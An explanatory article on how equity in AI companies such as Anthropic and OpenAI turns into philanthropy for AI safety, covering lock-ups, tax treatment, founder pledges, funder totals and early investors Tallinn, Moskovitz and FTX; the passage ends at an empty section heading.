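# AI company shares as a source of AI safety philanthropy

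## How shares in AI companies become money for safety work

AI safety work is research, testing, policy work and advocacy meant to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. AI companies do some of it in-house, and several governments run institutes for it, but many independent organisations in the field depend on donations. Their largest donors by far have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

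A newer source of money is AI wealth, which comes from shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The nonprofit that controls its rival OpenAI owns a large stake in that company. If even part of this wealth reaches safety organisations, the people who profit from building the technology will also be paying to contain its risks. People can disagree about whether that is generosity or an obligation, and about whether safety work should rely on charity at all. Both arguments depend on how shares in an AI company become grants and how much money has come that way so far.

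### From share to grant

Employees of young technology companies usually receive part of their pay as shares or rights to acquire shares. These vest in instalments over several years, so the employee comes to own them outright in stages. Vesting does not produce cash. While the company is private, there is no public market for its shares, and the company normally controls who may sell them, to whom and when.

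One way employees can turn their shares into cash is through a sale that the company organises. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered in 2025 to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, up to $2 million per person. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that the company opened a far larger sale, of up to $6 billion, in February 2026. Employees who sell this way pay tax on the proceeds and can keep the remaining cash or give it to charity.

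The other option is to donate the shares without selling them first. While the company is private, this also requires its permission, which can be slow to come. OpenAI ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 but didn't hold the next one until November 2025, about 18 months later than planned, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Employees then had little time to decide how much to give and get tax advice.

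An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, removes most of these obstacles gradually. Insiders normally agree to a lock-up, a period after the IPO in which they may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Up to 316 million shares could become available for sale on the first trading day, roughly 1.6 billion within 76 days, and the largest blocks only after the company has reported results in 2027, according to the prospectus schedule cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Employees can sell 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most staff must sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day waiting period for many of them. The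 founders must wait longest, 365 days, to sell most of their stock, as Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported.

The restrictions delay donations because they cover gifts as well as sales. The Associated Press reported, in an article KSL published after the listing, that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. So the IPO made Anthropic's staff rich on paper in November 2026, but charities could receive little of their stock that winter.

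Donors can give their shares to several kinds of recipient. A few donors set up a private foundation, a charity that one person or family funds and usually controls. A simpler option is a donor-advised fund, an account at an existing charity. That charity legally owns whatever the donor puts in, and the donor advises on when and where to grant it. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy, and matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own.

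A donor can also give shares directly to an organisation that does safety work. Coefficient Giving now does something similar with the stakes it acquires when it invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by the grantmaking platform, reports that Coefficient donates this equity to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. Coefficient does this to avoid having a financial interest in companies that would be affected by the AI policy work it funds. Shares in AI companies can therefore go to charity without funding AI safety.

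### Why donors give shares and not cash

US tax law makes a gift of shares that have risen in value considerably cheaper than a gift of cash. Suppose an employee holds $1 million of stock that cost her almost nothing, and has owned it for more than a year. If she sells first, she owes federal tax of up to 23.8% on the gain, which leaves about $762,000 to donate. If she gives the stock unsold to a public charity, the charity can sell it tax-free and keep the full $1 million. She pays no tax on the gain and may still deduct the full market value from her taxable income, up to 30% of that year's income, with five further years to use what is left over. (Since 2026 the deduction saves top-rate taxpayers at most 35 cents per dollar, and a small first slice of giving earns no deduction.)

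For this purpose a donor-advised fund counts as a public charity. A private foundation does not, so a donor who gives unlisted shares to her own foundation can generally deduct only what she paid for them. This gives the staff of a private AI company a strong reason to prefer donor-advised funds. Once the shares trade publicly, gifts to a foundation are also deductible at market value, though with a lower yearly limit than for a donor-advised fund.

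The tax advantage of donating shares depends on how the employee got them. Many companies pay in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and the employee owes income tax on the shares' full value when they arrive. Donating the shares avoids tax only on their growth after that date. An early employee who bought shares cheaply years ago therefore has much more to gain from donating them than a colleague whose units turned into stock at the IPO.

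The timing of the tax deduction matters most for safety organisations. Donors get the deduction in the year they put shares into a donor-advised fund, even if the fund makes no grants that year. An IPO often sharply raises a donor's taxable income, so advisers have good reason to tell clients to fill an account quickly and choose the causes later. Once the shares are in the fund, the donor has no further tax incentive to make grants.

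Donor-advised funds and private foundations can pay for research and much policy work, but section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charities that can receive deductible gifts, bars them from taking part in election campaigns. A donor who wants to back a candidate who favours AI regulation has to use taxed money.

### Pledged, set aside, held, granted

Reports on AI philanthropy often put very different sums side by side. It helps to sort them by who controls the money.

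A pledge is a stated intention to give, and the donor still owns the pledged assets. Anthropic's founders have made a pledge that the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the IPO price. Several senior people at Anthropic have also signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of one's income, which Transformer notes is not legally binding. The dollar value of pledged shares also changes with the share price. Anthropic's stock closed its first day 17.1% above the issue price, then fell by as much as 10% before the market opened the next day.

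Evidence from past fortunes is mixed on whether such promises lead to gifts. David Callahan, the editor of the news site *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction" at first, partly because they are busy. He expects the Anthropic founders to follow through eventually. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

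Money is legally set aside when its owner has given up the freedom to spend it privately but no independent charity has received it yet. The clearest candidate is the 5% of its shares that Anthropic assigned in October 2026 to its Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns. How strictly such an arrangement restricts the owner depends on its terms, which can't be inferred from a headline figure.

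Once a charity holds the assets, the gift is irrevocable, but the organisations doing the work may not have received any money yet. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. The couple can no longer profit from that stake, but the transfer is not the same as $500 million in grants. US law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, so a foundation whose investments grow faster than that can comply indefinitely without shrinking. Individual donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, so a donor could claim a deduction in 2026 and leave the balance untouched for decades.

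Only money granted to a working organisation pays for researchers, computing power or campaigns, and a grant may be announced, approved or paid out. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026. It had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures from *Inside Philanthropy* that Manifund cites. Many large grants also run for several years. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Counting the full amount as 2026 spending would overstate what Epoch can spend that year.

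### The polluter-pays principle

If the makers of a risky product fund the work of making it safe, the arrangement resembles the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy, under which whoever causes a harm or a risk should bear the cost of preventing and repairing it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a narrow version in a May 1972 recommendation on the economics of environmental policy, under which polluters should bear the expense of the prevention and control measures that public authorities decide on. Governments gave the idea wider standing in Principle 16 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which calls on national authorities to promote the "internalization of environmental costs", on the approach that the polluter should in principle bear the cost of pollution.

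The case for applying the polluter-pays principle to AI developers is that, as with pollution, much of the harm would fall on outsiders. A developer earns the revenue from a new model, while people with no stake in the company would bear much of the damage from its misuse or malfunction. Economists call such a cost an externality. If outsiders pay to study and reduce the danger, the product looks cheaper than it is, and its maker has less reason for care. However, the OECD recommendation and the Rio Declaration are both addressed to governments, which can compel payment. A shareholder's donation is voluntary, and whether it can satisfy the principle is disputed. The answer also depends on whether most of the money for safety work comes from AI shareholders in the first place.

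### Where the money comes from now

Manifund publishes the most useful breakdown by funder, last updated on 1 November 2026. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The table covers philanthropic grants and leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
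| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Donors it advises, not named |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Over a dozen donors; none from major AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn; from 2026 also Moskovitz |
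| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Several donors, not named |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mixed |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with Coefficient Giving providing 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Both totals are less certain than they look. Coefficient's AI giving for 2025 comes to $157 million, $351 million or $409 million, depending on what is counted. The lowest figure, from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), covers only technical research. The middle figure adds security and the training of new people for the field. Manifund's figure of $409 million includes every published grant from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which supports work on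 global catastrophic risks more broadly.

Coefficient's 2026 figure is a forecast of commitments, and grantees will receive the cash over several years. Coefficient said in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone. By 1 November, its public database showed only about $287 million of 2026 grants from the same two funds. This is partly because the database omits some very large grants that Coefficient has announced, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

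TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes Coefficient's past funding as "overwhelmingly" from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, likewise credits the couple with most of the $7 billion that Coefficient had given to all causes by September. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $1 billion, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. It gives no separate split for AI. If none of the outside money went to AI, Good Ventures paid for the whole $409 million of AI funding; if around $200 million did, it paid for about half. Its share was probably closer to the whole, because when Coefficient described its outside fundraising to Transformer, the example it gave was more than $300 million over several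 years for global health and wellbeing. That would mean Moskovitz and Tuna supplied nearly 70% of all the 2025 giving in the table.

The part that came from shares in AI companies is much harder to estimate, but it was clearly the smaller one in 2025. The most visible donor with large AI holdings was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recommended about $34 million that year, 86% of which went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Even that money may not have come from AI shares, since Tallinn had a fortune before he owned any. If we generously assume that all of it did, along with every dollar from Longview, Macroscopic, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the smaller funders, AI shares supplied about $147 million, or a quarter of the total. Donations from AI employees through Coefficient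 could raise that figure somewhat. The true proportion was probably well below a quarter, though nobody has published the data needed to confirm this.

In 2026 the balance begins to shift towards AI wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million would be about 14% of the year's total, and its assets are almost by definition AI wealth. The $250 million is also an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity and young people's use of AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Meanwhile, Moskovitz's money has spread beyond Coefficient. He provides $29.0 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, compared with Tallinn's $34.1 million, so a fund long associated with one AI investor now gets nearly half its money from Facebook wealth.

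The analysis above does not count the Facebook fortune as AI wealth, because Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 and the company built its value on advertising long before it trained a large language model. A donor in that position has a much weaker link to the risk than someone whose fortune exists because Anthropic or OpenAI advanced the technology. This choice is open to challenge, since Meta, Facebook's parent company, now develops advanced AI models, as does Google, the source of the Schmidts' fortune. Under a literal reading of the definition, nearly all the identifiable money in the table is AI wealth and the premise is true, but that reading hides the difference in how closely donors are linked to the risk.

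The public may remain unable to trace donations from AI company staff, even as the amounts grow. A charity that runs donor-advised funds reports the grants it makes, but it does not have to disclose which donor's account each one came from. An Anthropic engineer could fund a safety organisation for years without her name or her employer's appearing in any public record.

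## Early investors: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and FTX

In May 2021, months after its founders had left OpenAI, Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A, a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors. MergerLinks (2021) lists Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz among the others. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, provided most of the $580 million raised in the next round. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all worried that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and funded work to prevent it. Moskovitz has since given his stake to a nonprofit, FTX's bankruptcy estate has sold its shares to repay customers, and only Tallinn appears to have remained a private investor.

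### Why Tallinn invested in companies he feared

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped build Skype and made his fortune from its sale in 2009. In March of that year he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on AI he had been reading, and the conversation persuaded him that AI was dangerous. Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. According to a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety.

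Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and sat on its board. By his own account, his fund skipped the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Press reports at the time put Google's price between $400 million and $650 million, so the stake would have brought in roughly $4 million to $6.5 million.

Tallinn also offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, but he never put money into OpenAI. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately, and he later led Anthropic's Series A. Public reports give the size of that round but not how much Tallinn invested.

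Tallinn told Semafor why he backed companies whose work frightened him: "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn’t care." A company sells a limited number of shares in a funding round, so if someone worried about safety buys them, an investor who cares only about returns can't, and the founders face less pressure to rush. Tallinn also wanted a voice inside the companies. His last reason was that if AI companies grew rich, he would have more money to spend on safety when AI was advancing fastest and safety work was most urgent.

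Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation" because one more competitor might make everyone move faster. He also turned down a seat on the board. In April 2026 he told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu that it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group he co-founded. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser joined the board.

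By 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most advanced experiments for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people in the industry worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building advanced AI systems. He now favoured a government limit on the computing power used to train new models.

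His influence has shrunk further since then. He told Hsu that each stakeholder has less say now that Anthropic and its board have grown, and that events move too fast for someone who doesn't live nearby to follow. He praised the company for holding back the release of its Mythos model in spring 2026, but said he had played no direct part in that decision. He added that he can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

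The displacement argument has also weakened since 2021. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, with large investment firms leading the May round. The entire Series A was about 0.2% of the May round. Even if Tallinn kept out some ordinary investors in 2021, such investors now provide most of the company's funding. His best remaining reason for investing is the proceeds, so it matters what he has given and where the money came from.

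### What Tallinn has given away

Much of Tallinn's giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each evaluator estimates how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, given how much that applicant has already received. Tallinn then rates how much he values letting each evaluator direct another dollar, given how much that evaluator has already directed. Software combines these judgements into proposed grants, which he can adjust. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025.

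The rounds listed in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* grew from a total of $5.4 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021 and $42.3 million in 2023, then fell to $24.0 million in 2024. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations had paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, so more than half of that money must have gone through other channels.

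For 2025, the fund recommended $34.3 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had planned. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $9.7 million of this as matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money from other donors. When the fund announced the results, it had paid out only about $6.7 million, through advance grants made during the round. The matching scheme is meant to make recipients less dependent on Tallinn, but it also means that he may never pay some of the money he pledged.

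The largest recommendation was $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which published a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control by the end of the decade. MIRI, which wants an international treaty to halt the race towards more powerful AI, was recommended for $1.6 million, most of it as a matching pledge. Such a treaty would stop Anthropic's main business, so Tallinn's investment in Anthropic hasn't kept him from funding its opponents.

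Before its 2026 rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in total, and it planned to announce its recommendations that autumn.

Little of the money Tallinn donated up to 2025 can have come from Anthropic. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge that tied his yearly giving to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price of $2,100, or $42 million, and he gave more than that. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, were hard to sell before the IPO, and Tallinn has said that holdings he can't easily turn into cash have been a big constraint on his giving. The DeepMind sale brought him far less than he now gives in a year.

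The size of Tallinn's Anthropic stake isn't public. Hsu suggested to him that it was worth about $10 billion, but warned that this figure came from an AI model and might be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it. If the stake is worth anywhere near that much, he has so far given a small fraction of what he could give once he can sell. His five-year pledge has ended, and it never covered the proceeds of his Anthropic shares specifically.

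Even if Tallinn gives all of it away, his defence also depends on the grants reducing risk, and he is less sure of this than most donors. He told Hsu that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning he can be fairly confident a grant will have an effect without knowing whether the effect will be good. He said much of the safety community's technical research also helped companies build more capable systems.

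### Moskovitz's stake and its transfer to a nonprofit

Moskovitz invested in the same round as Tallinn, and the amount isn't public either. In 2025, he and Tuna moved his stake, reportedly worth $500 million, to a nonprofit. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they did this to avoid profiting personally, according to the Associated Press. The couple has not disclosed which nonprofit received the stake.

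The stake they gave up would be worth about $3.3 billion at Anthropic's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, if the $500 million estimate reflects the company's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion. This figure allows for the new shares Anthropic sold between the two valuations. If the estimate used an older, lower valuation, the stake would be worth more. Fortune put Moskovitz's wealth at $10 billion in November 2025, so keeping the shares might have made him about a third richer within a year.

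Coefficient's grants support research and policy proposals that could help or hurt Anthropic. While the couple owned the shares, people could suspect that a grant was meant to enrich them. Now neither of them can legally profit from the shares, even if they later regret the transfer.

However, the nonprofit still benefits when Anthropic's value rises. If it has kept the shares, it has gained close to $3 billion on paper since the transfer, several times what Coefficient gave to AI work in 2025. People who care about the nonprofit's grants therefore have a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, even though none of them can keep the money. Critics who complain that Coefficient's grants favour Anthropic can still point to this financial link, although it is weaker than private ownership.

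Coefficient avoids such a link in its own investments by passing the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Selling the Anthropic shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere would have a similar effect. Because the recipient of the Anthropic shares is undisclosed, outsiders can't check whether it has sold any, who decides on its grants, or whether it is legally required to pay out anything each year. They also can't tell how much of the money will go to AI safety.

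Moskovitz's transfer of the shares in 2025 also doesn't undo the effect of his 2021 investment, which Anthropic spent on building the company.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Moskovitz and Tuna had funded an AI company once before, as donors. In 2017 their foundation, Good Ventures, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit and would not release ChatGPT for another five years. According to Newsio, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

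The grant was $10 million a year, and with it Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from the research it funded. It was in effect buying influence over a laboratory that it thought might become important.

The same document disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later joined OpenAI, and in 2021 the siblings co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Karnofsky was the person best placed to assess whether OpenAI deserved the money. Disclosing his ties lets readers discount his judgement, but it doesn't make that judgement independent.

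Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). During those years OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, so his seat didn't keep it a small research nonprofit. It is hard to say whether he made OpenAI more careful, because outsiders can't see what the board would have done without him.

Good Ventures' $30 million grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI has said it received as a nonprofit. Good Ventures received no shares in return, so it has made nothing from OpenAI's later success.

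### FTX's stake and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried put far more into Anthropic than the Series A investors had. FTX bought about $500 million of the company's $580 million Series B, or 86% of the round. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other participants. Anthropic announced the round in April 2022, although some accounts, including Smalera's, date FTX's purchase to 2021. By Tallinn's account, FTX's shares carried no votes.

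At about the same time, he became one of the largest donors to AI safety. His FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. By the end of June, the fund had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments, according to its own update. Many organisations hired people and made plans based on its promises.

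FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that it no longer had. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days and warned grantees that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX's estate also reclaimed grants that charities had already received, since US bankruptcy law allows an estate to recover some payments, including gifts, that an insolvent company made before it failed. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

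The Future Fund's collapse is why safety organisations worry about relying on a single new fortune. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic staff don't carry the same danger, because employees earned their shares legitimately and nobody could claw the donations back even if the whole industry crashed. He is right about grants that charities have already received. But a crash in Anthropic's share price would still wipe out grants that donors had only promised, and the Future Fund's unpaid promises caused much of the damage in 2022.

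FTX's shares in Anthropic passed to its bankruptcy estate. Fortune reported that the estate sold them to institutional investors in 2024 and that the proceeds went towards repaying customers. Fortune and Smalera both give the price as $884 million, but that covers only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares. The estate sold the rest a few months later for roughly $450 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer belonged to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. Bankman-Fried might once have used the shares to pay for safety work, but they went to the kind of investor Tallinn had hoped to displace.

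The estate sold long before most of the rise in Anthropic's value. Had it kept its stake of roughly 8%, the stake would be worth less than $120 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024, and each issue dilutes existing holders. If a company raises $30 billion and is worth $380 billion afterwards, the new investors own 30/380 of it, or 7.9%, and everyone else's percentage shrinks by the same proportion. The table applies this calculation to each major share sale after the estate sold.

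| Share sale | Money raised | Valuation afterwards | Share going to new investors | What FTX's 8% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| IPO, November 2026 | $81bn | $1,500bn | 5.4% | 5.7% |

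At the IPO price, 5.7% of Anthropic is worth about $85 billion. The table leaves out shares that Anthropic gave to its staff, shares issued when Amazon's and Google's loans converted into stock, and any created for its Public Benefit Fund. If these diluted FTX's holding by another quarter, the stake would be worth $64 billion. A reasonable estimate is therefore $60 billion to $85 billion, or around 45 to 65 times what the estate received.

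The estate's job was to turn FTX's assets into cash for creditors who had waited more than a year for their money. Keeping billions of their dollars in one unlisted company would have been reckless, even though the sale looks like a terrible mistake in hindsight. Holding the shares wouldn't have produced a windfall for AI safety, because the estate owed their value to the creditors.

### Did they help create the risk or only profit from it?

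Someone who buys new shares gives money to the company, which can spend it on researchers and computing power, while someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner. Mubadala's money went to FTX's creditors, so its purchase did almost nothing to build Anthropic. Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX all bought new shares when the company was small, so on the face of it, all of them helped to create whatever risk Anthropic poses.

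Tallinn defends his investment in Anthropic by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capitalists would have backed the company from the beginning if he had not, perhaps on better terms for the founders. Other groups that left OpenAI did raise venture capital. If he is right, the company would have been just as large and the technology just as dangerous without his money, but someone else would have owned his shares and would probably have spent less of the profit on safety.

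There is some evidence for this. Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic by early 2023, less than two years after the Series A. Few experienced investors would have doubted that former leaders of OpenAI's research could raise money.

But the more replaceable the money was, the weaker Tallinn's original plan to displace investors who didn't care about safety. A venture capital firm that loses a place in Anthropic's funding round can put its money into another AI company. Investing in Anthropic could change who owned that company, but with so many willing investors, it could do little to reduce the amount of money going into AI from investors who didn't care about safety.

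The reply to Tallinn is that early money is the hardest to replace. When he and Moskovitz invested in May 2021, Anthropic had no product or revenue, and ChatGPT's release was still a year and a half away. Investors had to bet on a small group of researchers who often spoke about the dangers of their own field. By May 2026 the company was raising $65 billion in a single round, and most individual investors could have dropped out with little effect. Even if another backer had eventually replaced Tallinn, the search might have delayed Anthropic by several months, which can be a serious disadvantage in a race between laboratories.

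Early investors also provide more than money. Tallinn concedes that having safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he isn't sure. Seeing his name and Moskovitz's among the investors might well have reassured a researcher worried about AI, which a conventional venture capital firm couldn't have done. Tallinn also believes that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' appetite for profit to shape their early strategy. If he is right, Anthropic could have raised money elsewhere but would have become a somewhat different company. It might have been more commercial from the start, or struggled to hire the people who made it successful.

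Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose early design for digital money influenced Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger, and he feared that owning shares would bias him in its favour. His refusal raises a further problem for the replaceability argument. Each investor can truthfully say that somebody else would have paid, but if all the safety-minded investors say so, they will finance a company they might have held back by refusing together. Tallinn has accepted that this criticism is fair, but he still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

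Some of what Tallinn says about the AI race also counts against him. He told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, once planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to slow down and make AI safe. Tallinn thinks the plan stopped working once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, joined the race. He led the first large investment in Anthropic, one of the companies he thinks made a safer path impossible. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos, which he hopes will relieve the pressure on its competitors, may partly make up for that.

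Anthropic would very probably have existed without Tallinn or Moskovitz. They may have brought it forward by some months and made it more attractive to cautious researchers, a real but modest contribution. Tallinn still stands to profit from his investment, while Moskovitz has given up the profit from his. Moskovitz's grant to OpenAI may have mattered more than his investment in Anthropic, because it made up so much of what OpenAI raised from donors.

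FTX's investment was probably the hardest of the three to replace. It was four times the size of the whole Series A, and Anthropic announced it before ChatGPT had shown investors how much language models could earn. Technology shares were falling in 2022, and it is very unclear who else would have paid $500 million for non-voting shares in a company without a product. FTX probably did more than the other two investors to speed Anthropic up, but Bankman-Fried kept none of the gain. Prosecutors argued at his trial that he had used customers' deposits to make investments like this one. If so, those customers did the most to pay for Anthropic's early growth, without knowing it. The bankruptcy court fixed what FTX owed them at the value of their accounts in November 2022.

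## The pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff

Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX paid for their shares in Anthropic. Its founders and employees got most of theirs for building the company, and they have promised far more to charity than the early investors have. The value of those promises changes daily because almost all of the money is still in Anthropic stock.

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The stock opened at $111.50 the next day, closed at $97.17 and was down to $87.64 by 23 November.

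### The founders' promise to give away 80%

Anthropic's seven founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Their stakes are nearly identical, at about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the US, puts the total at about 1.69 billion shares in *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Four-fifths of that is 1.35 billion shares, which at $83 each are worth the $112 billion reported in most headlines.

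Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the pledge public in an essay in January 2026. According to World Journal, he argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. The pledge has stayed at 80%, but estimates of its value have risen quickly since then. In March, Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, using Forbes' estimate of the founders' holdings and Anthropic's valuation at the time, $380 billion. By October, the last private share price implied nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the opening price on the first day of trading, the pledge would have been worth about $151 billion.

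In its S-1, the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, Canelakes reports. This wording probably protects the company if a founder keeps the shares, since investors might otherwise claim that the prospectus had misled them. It also leaves charities with no claim on the money. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

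Even a founder who keeps the pledge in full may send little to working charities for years. World Journal reports that the founders can fulfil it through direct gifts, private foundations or donor-advised funds. If they put all $112 billion into private foundations, the 5% payout rule would require them to spend roughly $5.6 billion a year, but the law requires no payout from donor-advised funds.

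The amount of stock will also slow its sale. The founders have pledged 1.35 billion shares, over a third more than Anthropic sold in its IPO. Charities that received all these shares at once couldn't sell them quickly without pushing the price down.

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing control of the company, a concern that often leads founders to hold on to theirs. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of shareholders' votes, and the founders decide together how to use it. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao explains in *Anthropic七名创始人身家均超130亿美元 IPO文件揭持股和控制权* (2026) that founders keep an equal say in that vote as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the IPO. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares, well beyond the pledge, and have the same influence. The arrangement ends only when fewer than three founders still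 qualify.

### How the donation match works

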